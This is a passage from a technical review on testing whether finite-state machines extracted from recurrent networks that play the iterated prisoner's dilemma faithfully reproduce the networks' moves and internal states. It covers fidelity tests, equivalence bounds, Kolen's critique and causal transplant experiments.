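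Networks trained this way came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting against each other if Weis and colleagues either identified the partner to them at the start of each game or removed the random strategies from training. The cooperation therefore seems to depend on learning to infer during play what the partner is like.

Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). They tested it in three steps.

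1. They trained a network against random strategies only. It learned to identify its partner and move towards the best reply within a game.
2. They froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, which means steering it into cooperating on unequal terms and taking a larger share of the payoff.
3. They trained two of the extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through changes to the weights.

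The steps worked for two training methods, but under the more conventional one, A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

All of this evidence comes from payoffs, moves and changes to the training. Weis and colleagues did not report extracting a machine or decoding the hidden states, so how the networks store what they infer is unknown. The ideal way to identify a random memory-one partner is to count its cooperations and defections after each of the four possible outcomes, which requires eight running totals. If the networks approximate these totals, any extraction method would have difficulty, because reducing them to a few states would lose information.

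A state in such a machine that defects early in a game could be part of an attempt at extortion instead of a punishment. Early in training, the networks tried to extort their partners at the start of a game and cooperated more in later rounds.

The other training method, predictive policy improvement, adds a complication because the network doesn't choose moves alone. It predicts how the game will continue, and a program simulates 15 rounds ahead and shifts the network's move probabilities towards the higher-scoring move. At Weis and colleagues' setting, a ten-point advantage raises the odds of the better move by only about 10%, so a machine extracted from the GRU alone would be close to the full policy but not identical to it. Extraction is simpler for the A2C networks because they choose their own moves.

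### Looking inside other networks

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) examined the hidden states of recurrent agents on a task other than the prisoner's dilemma. It tested trained agents with 46 partners who differed in speed and ability. Linear probes could predict a partner's speed from the agent's hidden state, but they did no better than a baseline at the start of an episode, so the agents had picked up the information during play.

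When an agent could not directly influence its partner's behaviour, its hidden states contained much less information about the partner's abilities, even less than those of an agent trained with only one partner. If the same is true of the prisoner's dilemma, a network trained against partners who ignore its moves may store little about them.

One study has looked inside a neural network while it plays the prisoner's dilemma, but the network is a language model. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, recorded 250 games between a 14-billion-parameter model and five fixed strategies. The model is a transformer with no hidden state that passes from round to round. Its prompt lists the last ten rounds instead, and it writes out its reasoning before each move.

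As the model reasoned, the researchers repeatedly asked it to identify the partner's strategy and choose a move. Its estimate of the strategy usually settled before its choice of move. Against tit-for-tat, it identified the strategy correctly only 51% of the time by the end of its reasoning, and its average probability of choosing the best move had fallen from 0.71 to 0.35. As defections accumulated in the record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a partner who always defects.

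The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into the words it was disposed to produce. These translations included words about punishment and retaliation in 70% of the segments of its reasoning against tit-for-tat and 68% against grim trigger, compared with 56% against an opponent that always defected and 59% against one that always cooperated. In many rounds, the written reasoning contained none of these words.

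The rate was highest, at 74%, against a partner who moved at random and so never punished anyone. The words may therefore reflect an unpredictable partner as much as a punishing one, and they aren't clear evidence that the model represents punishment internally. The effect of such concepts on the model's moves is also untested, though Das and Dube suggest removing them from its activity as a future experiment. The study doesn't extract a machine, and its labels come from vocabulary, whereas a punishment state in a Moore machine depends on transitions.

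### The missing study

No published study appears to apply QBN extraction to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Koul and colleagues and Danesh and colleagues worked mainly on Atari games and control tasks. *A2* (2019) adapted the method to a controller that has to withstand strong disturbances. Hudák and colleagues used other methods to extract controllers from policies trained by reinforcement learning on planning problems. Zhao and colleagues and Weis and colleagues trained suitable networks on the prisoner's dilemma, but studied them through their play.

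The gap is probably due more to the two groups' aims than to technical difficulty. Researchers who develop extraction methods want to show that they work on large or practical problems, while those who train networks on social dilemmas want to know whether the networks cooperate. The networks are small, and their observations are already discrete. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, so another team could retrain their GRU policies and extract a machine from each run.

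Extracting finite-state machines from the ten POLA runs could show whether they learned the same response to defection. If the machines were small and similar, that would be the first direct evidence that payoff training on this game produces compact strategies in a recurrent network. If the machines kept growing with the length of the games, the networks might instead be keeping a running estimate of how cooperative the partner is.

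## Testing whether the machine acts as the network does

A researcher needs to know that an extracted machine plays as the network does before using it to identify punishment or forgiveness in the network's strategy. Behavioural fidelity is the extent to which the two choose the same moves after the same histories. Whether the machine's states match anything inside the network is a separate question, which requires interventions on the hidden state. The table lists five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with two different strategies that would pass it.

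| Test | Two strategies that pass | How they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same average payoff | D, C, D, C… and C, D, C, D…, against tit-for-two-tats | They make opposite moves in every round |
| Same moves in ordinary play | Tit-for-two-tats and always cooperate, against a partner who rarely defects | Only one punishes two defections in a row |
| Same moves against unfamiliar partners | Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, against six textbook strategies | Only one forgives |
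| Same moves after every history of up to ten partner moves | Grim trigger and a machine that punishes for ten rounds | One punishment ends |
| Proof of the same most probable move after every history | Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat | One forgives a third of defections |

The order is only rough, because a 100-round game includes long histories that a test of short ones doesn't cover. If a network changes its strategy in round 50, the extracted machine could pass the fourth test but fail the second, so it makes sense to run both.

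### Equal scores

Payoffs are the easiest to compare, and Koul and colleagues report only scores for their Atari machines. Their Pong machines matched the original network's 21 points, but equal scores don't show that the machines moved the paddle as the network did.

The pruning experiments by Danesh and colleagues show that two policies can earn the same score but act differently. They removed every decision point from a Breakout machine with 2,479 states, and its score stayed at 404. The pruned machine ignored the screen, so it played differently wherever the original would have taken a deleted branch. Danesh and colleagues compare such branches to a driver's choice between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is odd or even. A driver who always takes the same route does just as well but follows a different rule.

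In the table's first example, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates, so both players average 4 points per round. If play is random, average returns over sampled games also make it hard to tell a correct policy from a lucky one, as Crayton points out.

### Rare histories in ordinary play

Comparing moves is a stricter test, but the result depends on which histories occur. Suppose a network plays tit-for-two-tats with a partner who cooperates except for random defections in 1% of rounds. The chance that the partner defects in both of two given neighbouring rounds is 1 in 10,000. A set of 100 games with 100 rounds each has 9,900 pairs of neighbouring rounds, so it contains about one double defection on average. In about 38% of such data sets, there is no double defection for the network to respond to.

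If the network cooperates on every move in the test data, a machine that always cooperates would match every move. If the data contain one double defection, that machine would usually still match 9,999 moves out of 10,000, even though it lacks the network's only punishment. Punishment and forgiveness often depend on histories like this one, which are rare because two players who have settled into cooperation seldom defect.

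Changing the partner works much better than recording more games of the same kind, in which three defections in a row would occur about once in 10,000 games. If the partner defects 30% of the time, 100 games contain about 890 double defections and 265 triple ones. Researchers should also report agreement separately for each type of recent history, because an overall average can hide a complete failure after double defections.

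Lasting differences are much easier to find. If the network played tit-for-tat and the machine played grim trigger, or the reverse, testing both against the partner who defects 1% of the time would quickly reveal the mismatch, because the two strategies disagree in nearly every round after the first defection.

### The Breakout failure

Mishandling a rare history can greatly lower a machine's score, as happened with Koul's Breakout machines. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The quantized bottlenecks reconstructed this rare situation badly, so the modified network never pressed the button, and the game timed out with a score far below the original network's.

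In the prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of error could be mistaken for a strategy. Suppose a network returns to cooperation after a long run of mutual defection, but the bottleneck reconstructs the hidden state badly at that point. The extracted machine might keep defecting, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network never resumes cooperation.

Koul and colleagues had already added random moves to their recordings. This made the bottlenecks more reliable, but the Breakout result shows that it did not fully solve the problem. Random moves produce many variations on ordinary play, but they probably also make it harder to clear a board, which takes a long run of accurate moves.

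Tests in the prisoner's dilemma should randomize the partner's moves. If a network observes only its partner's last move, randomizing the network's own moves has no direct effect on its hidden state. It can affect later observations only through the partner's responses, and some partners play the same way whatever the network does.

### Measuring again after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning raised the Breakout scores of the networks with bottlenecks from 25–85 points to about 400, but it also changed the networks, so any earlier measurement of their agreement with the original no longer applies. Minimization can also change behaviour if the transition table is incomplete, so the safest check is to compare the final machine directly with the original network.

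This check needs histories that are not in the recorded games. Fine-tuning uses those games, so agreement on them mainly shows that the fine-tuning worked. If the games contain few double defections, fine-tuning could restore normal cooperation and still change how the network responds to a second defection.

### Unfamiliar partners

Testing against more partners helps only if they produce new histories. Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat, and a researcher tests whether an extracted machine matches it against six partners: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Pavlov and tit-for-two-tats. Five of these never defect first, so they always cooperate with the network. The other always defects. The six partners therefore produce only two different sequences of moves, however many games they play.

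Grim trigger would make the same moves as tit-for-tat in all six matches, because none of these partners cooperates after defecting. The test would therefore not show whether a strategy forgives defection.

The population in Crayton's policy-writing task also includes a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection and a player that alternates between C and D. Either would separate the two strategies within four rounds. Crayton adds randomly generated machines, which can produce histories that a researcher might not think to try.

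### Every history up to a fixed depth

There are only 2,047 histories of up to ten partner moves, so a program can try them all, as Crayton did to score extracted machines. Two different strategies can still agree on every one of these histories. For example, a machine might respond to a defection by defecting for ten rounds, regardless of what its partner does, and then return to its cooperating state. If the partner defects in round 1, this machine defects in rounds 2 to 11 and cooperates in round 12, while grim trigger defects from round 2 onward. The two therefore first disagree after a history of 11 moves.

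Two finite-state machines with n and m states are equivalent if they agree on every history of up to n + m − 2 moves. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, prove this by treating the two machines as a single machine with n + m states and applying the splitting procedure from minimization. The procedure starts with two groups of states and ends with at most n + m, so it needs at most n + m − 2 rounds, each looking one move further ahead. If the two starting states are still in the same group after those rounds, no history can separate them.

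Grim trigger has 2 states and the ten-round punisher has 11, so the required depth is 2 + 11 − 2 = 11. They first differ at exactly that depth, so no smaller general bound is possible. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that a more obvious argument, which follows pairs of states through both machines, gives the weaker bound nm − 1. Here that bound is 21, and an exhaustive check to that depth would involve about 4.2 million histories instead of 4,095.

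If the transition tables of both machines are available, the splitting procedure can determine whether they behave identically without trying any histories. Marzouk notes that the time to compare two deterministic machines grows only polynomially with their size. A researcher can therefore easily check whether an extracted machine is a textbook strategy, or whether two training runs produced the same machine.

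### Why the bound doesn't cover the network

Applying the bound to a network requires knowing how many states the network has. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that no finite set of tests is enough to check a system from the outside without some assumption about it, and that testers usually assume a maximum number of states. They consider a small maximum unrealistic, since every additional yes-or-no variable inside the system can double the number of states.

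With exact arithmetic, a recurrent network that follows the majority rule has infinitely many states. On a real computer the number is finite, but 32 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers have 2^1,024 possible combinations, or about 10^308, and the bound would require agreement on histories of about that many moves. The small size of the extracted machine doesn't help, because we can infer something about the network from it only if we already know the machine is faithful.

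A researcher can still obtain a guarantee that holds if the network has no more than m states. For a three-state machine, this requires testing 4,095 histories if m is 10, about 4 million if m is 20 and about 4 billion if m is 30.

For larger machines, more selective tests take fewer moves than trying every history. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes tests that visit each state of the extracted machine, try every short sequence of extra moves from there, and then use continuations that tell the machine's states apart. The number of moves grows exponentially only with m − n, the number of extra states the network might have. For a 20-state machine and a network assumed to have at most 22 states, the formula gives roughly 64,000 moves in total, ignoring constant factors. Exhaustive testing to the required depth of 40 would mean trying about 2 trillion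 histories.

Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption, that a few chosen histories followed by at most k more moves can reach every state of the system. They prove that two existing testing methods find every fault in systems that satisfy this assumption. For an extracted tit-for-two-tats machine, the chosen histories could be the empty history, D and DD, which lead to its three states. With k = 5, the assumption then allows up to 127 states, but it excludes a network that starts to defect only after 50 rounds of cooperation.

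### The difficulty of deciding equivalence

Analysing the weights instead of running the network doesn't provide a general way to test whether the machine acts as the network does. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) builds on an older result that some recurrent networks can carry out any computation if their numbers have unlimited precision. A single hidden unit can store a string of any length in the digits of a fraction, which then serves as a stack, and two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program.

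*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) uses recurrent networks' ability to run programs to prove that no algorithm can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove the same for a network and a probabilistic finite automaton, even if the automaton has only one state. Their networks assign probabilities to strings, but the argument also works for networks that choose moves. A network could run a program in its hidden state, cooperating while the program runs and defecting when it stops. This network would be equivalent to an always-cooperating machine only if the program never stopped. An algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

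The problem becomes decidable if the length of the histories is limited, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved in exponential time. Checking all the short histories is still quick. The difficulty is relative to the number of binary digits needed to write the limit, and a limit of a million rounds takes only 20 digits.

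Marzouk and de la Higuera also studied how hard it is to decide whether a network's probabilities ever differ from an automaton's by more than a chosen amount. This is NP-hard when string length is limited, even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision. The network in their proof doesn't use memory, and the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can take many paths through its states for the same string. The proof therefore doesn't show that it is hard to compare a network with a deterministic extracted machine. They also leave open whether exact equivalence is undecidable for networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which LSTMs and GRUs normally use.

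None of these results rules out a proof for one particular network. One approach is to find a region of the hidden space for each machine state, with the network's initial hidden state in the region for the machine's starting state. The proof then has to establish two facts:

- everywhere in a region, the network makes the move of the corresponding machine state;
- each observation takes every point in a region to the region for the machine's next state.

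The network can then never leave these regions, so it agrees with the machine after histories of any length. Papazov and colleagues relied on a similar condition for some of their networks, but supported it only with experiments. For a network that randomizes its moves, the proof must also cover the move probabilities, because generous tit-for-tat and plain tit-for-tat would otherwise be indistinguishable.

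## Testing whether the machine's states are the network's own

An extracted machine can predict every move a network makes and still misrepresent how the network stores information about past moves. State-level faithfulness is the stronger claim that the machine's states and transitions correspond to the network's hidden states and updates. Stating this claim exactly requires an encoder e, which assigns one machine state to each hidden state. Both a QBN and a clustering of hidden states provide one.

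The claim holds if the encoder assigns the network's starting hidden state to q₀ and if, for every hidden state h that the network can reach and every observation o,

- e(φ(h, o)) = τ(e(h), o);
- the network's more probable move in h is λ(e(h)).

The equation compares two routes from a hidden state to the next machine state. A program can update the hidden state and then encode the result, or it can encode the hidden state and then look up the transition in the machine's table. If both routes always end at the same machine state, encoding and updating commute. For a network that randomizes, the move probabilities must also match.

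When this commuting condition holds, the machine and the network make the same moves after every history, because they start in matching states and each observation keeps them in matching states. However, a machine can make the same moves as the network after every history without meeting the condition.

### Two networks that play tit-for-tat

Suppose network A stores the partner's last two moves as a pair (x, y), where x is 1 if the last move was a defection and y is 1 if the move before it was. Network B stores only x. Both networks defect only when x is 1, so both play tit-for-tat. A three-state machine can also play tit-for-tat, with one state for cooperation, one for a first defection, and one for two or more defections in a row.

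| Partner's moves so far | Network A's hidden state | Network B's hidden state | Machine state | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | C |
| D | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | D |
| DD | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | D |
| DDC | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | C |

For network A, the encoder can assign (0, 0) and (0, 1) to state 0, (1, 0) to state 1 and (1, 1) to state 2, and the condition then holds everywhere. No encoder works for network B, because its hidden state is the same after D and DD. Any encoder therefore gives both histories the same machine state, but the machine is in state 1 after D and in state 2 after DD. The machine predicts both networks perfectly, but it describes only network A's memory.

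The example depends on the machine having one more state than tit-for-tat needs. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden states to mimic the minimal machine. The basic reason is that a hidden state determines all the network's later moves, so an encoder can always assign it to the minimal machine's state with the same future moves. Networks A and B both satisfy the condition for the two-state machine.

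So if a minimal machine predicts every move, a suitable encoder always exists, and its existence adds no information. The condition is informative only if the encoder is restricted. For example, two networks could play Pavlov from the partner's moves alone in different ways. One stores a number that switches between 0 and 1 whenever the partner defects. The other counts the partner's defections and cooperates when the count is even. An encoder that compares the stored number with a cut-off works for the switching network but not for the counting one, whose hidden states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on alternate between the two machine states. An encoder that computes whether the count is odd or even would satisfy the condition, but the resulting diagram would not show that the network counts.

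The proof method described earlier, which uses one region of the hidden space for each machine state, amounts to a stricter version of the condition. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent networks, sets out this version formally. It must hold at every point in a region, even those that never occur in play, which matters if noise or an experimenter pushes the network off its usual path.

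### Comparing trained agents with ideal ones

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested a similar condition on recurrent networks, though not on the prisoner's dilemma. They used 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, and in four it chose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards. The ideal agent for each task keeps a short summary of the past. When each option either succeeds or fails, for example, the agent needs only the number of successes and failures for each.

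Mikulik and colleagues say that one machine simulates another if a map between their states preserves both transitions and outputs, which restates the commuting condition. The hidden states here are continuous, so an exact match was not feasible. Instead, they trained a small network to map one agent's states to the other's, then measured how far the mapped states were from the real ones and how much the outputs changed when the mapped states replaced the real ones.

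Mapping the trained agents' states to the ideal agents' states worked well on both measures, but mapping in the opposite direction often gave the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained agents store more than they need. An ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the totals matter, but a trained agent may be in a different state after each. A map from the trained agent to the ideal one can merge those two states, but a map in the other direction cannot split one state into two.

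Likewise, network A's hidden state determines the state of the two-state machine for tit-for-tat, but the machine state does not determine y. State-level faithfulness requires only the map from network to machine. Testing the other direction as well can show whether the network stores anything that the machine leaves out.

As a control, Mikulik and colleagues also tested untrained networks. On the tasks with two options, these often matched the ideal agents' states about as closely as trained networks did. The researchers think that a large random network gives nearly every history its own hidden state, so a flexible map can recover almost any summary of the past from those states. A close match between states therefore means little without the same test on an untrained network.

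In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a wider set of tasks, including one where the player can give up some reward for noisy clues before choosing between two doors. Agents trained only on reward could reach an optimal policy and still lack the ideal agent's compact states. Agents with an extra module, trained to predict the next observation and reward, learned states closer to the ideal agent's. Training a prisoner's dilemma network to predict its partner's next move might make its memory easier to extract, but it would also change the network under study.

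### Kolen's objection

The best-known criticism of extraction is that the researcher's choice of how to divide the hidden space creates the states that the method then finds. *Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1994) used two examples to make this argument against the clustering methods of the early 1990s.

In a chaotic network, tiny differences between hidden states grow exponentially. Kolen built a network with three hidden units and no input, whose output is A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points fell on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. Points from any region of the hidden space, however small, eventually spread apart in this way, so an extracted machine would seem to move at random between its states even though the network is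 deterministic.

The other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" or "l" according to which side of a line the dot is on. This gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. No finite-state machine can recognize the set of records produced by wheels of all speeds, because it would have to compare runs of unlimited length. If the observer divides the circle into three parts, the records fall into an even more complex class of languages. The wheel has not changed, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from how the observer measures it.

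The chaotic network is the more serious problem for the prisoner's dilemma. When the circle has two parts, a single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs, so the unlimited comparison comes only from pooling many wheels. The game also fixes how outputs are divided, since the network has to play C or D. Researchers choose how to divide the hidden states, but the commuting condition rules out many choices, such as sorting a tit-for-two-tats network's hidden states into just two clusters, one for each move.

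Kolen is right that more than one division can satisfy the condition. Network A satisfies it for both the two-state machine and the three-state one, so neither is the only correct machine. The researcher's choice between them determines how much of the network's memory appears in the diagram.

### Three replies to Kolen

One reply is that a network on a real computer has finite precision and is therefore already a finite-state machine. Maass and Orponen (1996) similarly proved, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, that any analog noise, however small, reduces a system's computing power to that of a finite automaton. Casey reached a similar conclusion for recurrent networks, but his original proof had a technical error, which he addressed in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

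This reply doesn't help much with extraction. It guarantees that some finite machine exists, but gives no reason to think that the five states a researcher has found are the right ones.

A better reply is that training can produce stable clusters. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks trained for long enough can become true finite automata, because their hidden states settle into attractors, regions that pull in nearby states. Small differences then shrink instead of growing, so Kolen's chaotic example no longer applies. A more recent example is van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, in which equivalent histories merged during training.

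Researchers can also measure whether differences between hidden states shrink. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) made paired runs of trained policies in mazes and video games, with a tiny disturbance to one run in each pair. The gap between the two runs shrank on average in the trained policies and grew in randomly initialized ones. The policies had settled into repeating the same task when they were measured, so the results don't show that trained networks are never chaotic. In a network that plays grim trigger, differences should shrink among hidden states that belong to the same machine state, while the hidden states from before and after the first defection should stay apart.

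The last reply is to make the network discrete. In *Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer built clustering into training because they assumed that the true hidden state is one of a finite set and that inaccurate weights have blurred it. Putting a QBN inside the loop has a similar effect. It removes differences between hidden states that share a code before those differences can grow, and the modified network satisfies the commuting condition exactly for its unminimized table.

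Kolen argued that the early work of this kind had only relocated the clustering algorithm. He had no objection if the goal was to obtain a machine and discard the network. But a discrete copy is evidence about the original network only if the rounding preserved the network's computation. One way to check is to take a hidden state h from the original network and the vector the QBN reconstructs from h's code, update both with the same observation, and compare the next codes. If they differ, the rounding removed information the network would have used.

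### Transplanting the memory of a defection

A causal test changes the network's hidden state and checks whether the network then acts as the machine predicts. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the obvious test is to copy the hidden state's record of a defection into a game where nobody defected.

1. Run the network against the partner histories CCD (the donor game) and CCC (the recipient game).
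2. Copy the donor's record of the defection into the recipient's hidden state.
3. Continue the recipient game with a fixed script of partner moves, and compare the network's moves with the machine's.

The table shows each strategy's predictions for the next four rounds, based on the machines that observe only the partner's moves. The partner's next three moves are CCC in one script and DCC in the other.

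| Strategy | After transplant, script CCC | After transplant, script DCC | No transplant, script DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C C C | D D C C | C D C C |
| Grim trigger | D D D D | D D D D | C D D D |
| Pavlov | D D D D | D C C C | C D D D |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C C | C D C C | C C C C |

With no transplant and the script CCC, all four strategies cooperate throughout. After a transplant, grim trigger and Pavlov make the same moves under CCC, so telling them apart requires the other script. The transplanted defection changes tit-for-two-tats' moves only if the partner defects again.

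Copying the entire hidden state would be too easy a test, because any machine that predicts the network's moves would pass. The network's future moves depend only on its hidden state and later observations, so after a complete transplant it must continue exactly as it would have in the donor game. A complete transplant can still check the experimental code and would expose any memory outside the hidden state, but it can't show which part of the hidden state holds the record.

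The informative version copies only the part that the encoder reads. If the encoder reads a single direction in the hidden space, represented by a vector v of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h_recipient + (v·h_donor − v·h_recipient) v

This gives the recipient the donor's value along v and changes nothing else. In network A, copying x from the donor makes the network defect. Copying only y never affects its moves, even though y perfectly records whether the partner defected in the round before last.

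Several controls make the result easier to interpret:

- Copying the same part from a donor in the same machine state should leave the moves unchanged.
- Copying everything except that part should also leave them unchanged.
- A random change of the same size should have little effect.
- Transplanting from CCC into CCD should cancel the punishment.

A partial transplant can also create a hidden state that never occurs in play. The risk is greater if the network also observes its own last move, because the transplanted state may encode a punishment that is inconsistent with the network's inputs. The commuting condition covers only reachable hidden states, so odd behaviour after such a transplant does not refute it, although it would count against the stricter version with regions.

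Scores from these tests depend heavily on which pairs of games the researcher chooses. If the donor and recipient are in the same machine state in 95% of pairs, a machine can score 95% even if every transplant that should change the network's behaviour fails. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that changing how one samples interventions changes the claim under test, and recommends declaring the sampling rule in advance. Its simplest formula requires 738 independent trials to estimate a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to get within 1 point. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of trials beforehand. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which the paper also provides.

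When histories are short, a program can test every donor-recipient pair instead of a sample. With six moves, there are 64 possible partner histories and so 4,096 ways to choose a donor and a recipient. The program can report the results separately for each pair of machine states.

### Interventions on other tasks

Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a maze. The player saw only the nine squares around it and returned to the start whenever it reached the goal, but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on later attempts. It usually needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they gave it a hidden state from a run that had already settled, the most common number of steps dropped to about 50.

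That result mostly confirms that the hidden state holds the knowledge of the maze, since the whole vector was copied. The partial transplants were more informative. Li and colleagues found the directions in the hidden space that correlated most strongly with the player's routes. When they kept the settled run's values along these directions and randomized all the others, the player still needed about 50 steps. When they randomized only these directions, it again needed about 250.

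So the player uses the information in the directions, which the correlations alone could not have shown. However, the directions do not form a finite-state machine. Similar routes had similar hidden states, and this correspondence extended over at least ten dimensions, which looks more like a continuous map of possible routes than a list of separate states.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger reason for caution about attributing states to a network. A hidden Markov model switches at random between a few unseen states, each with its own probabilities for the possible outputs. The study trained recurrent networks to reproduce the output statistics of such models, with random noise as the only input. Without noise, each trained network settled to a single point, rather than having a separate attractor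 for each state of the model. With noise, its hidden state travelled around closed loops, moving slowly through some regions and quickly between them.

The slow regions corresponded to outputs rather than to the model's states. Increasing the number of states in a chain from two to five produced no new slow regions. The networks captured the finer differences when converting hidden states into output probabilities. A five-state model could therefore describe the behaviour well even though the hidden space did not contain five clusters.

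Torre and colleagues then tested their account by changing the activity of particular units. In a network imitating a two-state model, they identified two groups of three units that started the transitions between slow regions. Silencing these units left the network stuck where it was, and doubling their activity made it overshoot. Interfering with unrelated units did not stop the switching. This is good evidence about the mechanism, and they found it by studying the network's continuous movement, which a table of states would have left out.

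A prisoner's dilemma network receives its partner's moves rather than a stream of noise, so it may well store its inputs differently. But the study shows why finding a stochastic controller that closely matches a network playing generous tit-for-tat would not establish how the network produces its moves.

### When the encoder does the work

Researchers need to limit the encoder even when they test with interventions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher maps parts of the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, swaps those parts between two runs, and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves the task can be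 matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions, the most important of which is that different inputs always produce different internal activity.

The proof concerns computations without loops, but a simple version of the problem arises for recurrent policies. Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat and has a different hidden state after every history. An encoder could then be a lookup table that identifies the history and returns whatever state a chosen machine would be in. Because the encoder would do all the tracking of the machine's state, it would satisfy the commuting condition whether the chosen machine was the two-state one, the three-state one, or a four-state one that also tracks whether the round number is odd or even.

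Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model has to identify which of two named people received something. With a flexible map, randomly initialized models that could not do the task matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of swaps. The theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, but these scores came from examples that were not used to train the map. Testing an encoder on new histories is therefore not enough. The encoder also has to do clearly better on the trained network than the same kind of encoder does on an untrained one.

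Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This is a reasonable default for a small prisoner's dilemma network, but it assumes the network stores information linearly. The network that plays Pavlov by counting would fail a linear test, even though its moves depend entirely on the count. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, so a faithfulness score means little without a description of the encoder used to compute it.

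Even a linear encoder can use the wrong direction. A researcher might train a linear probe to predict whether the partner defected in the last round, then use the probe's direction as v in the transplant. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the probes that predict best can be nearly useless for this. They tested a small transformer and Llama-2-7B, a language model in which an earlier study had found a direction that influences the birth years the model gives for named people. Swapping activity along an ordinary probe's direction barely changed Llama's answers, leaving the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A regularized probe, whose training penalizes large weights, predicted birth years less accurately but reduced the error after a swap to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to make swaps work reduced it to 6.4.

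The reason lies in how a probe assigns its weights. If the directions are chosen so that activity along one is uncorrelated with activity along the others, the weight on each is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction, which the network uses, has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.4 with the partner's defection. Another hardly varies at all, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.4 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are about 0.36 and 0.01.

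A transplant may therefore fail because of the probe. Before concluding that a network does not use its record of a defection, a researcher should fit the probe with several penalties, choose the penalty whose transplants best match the machine's predictions, and then measure its success on games not used to choose it.
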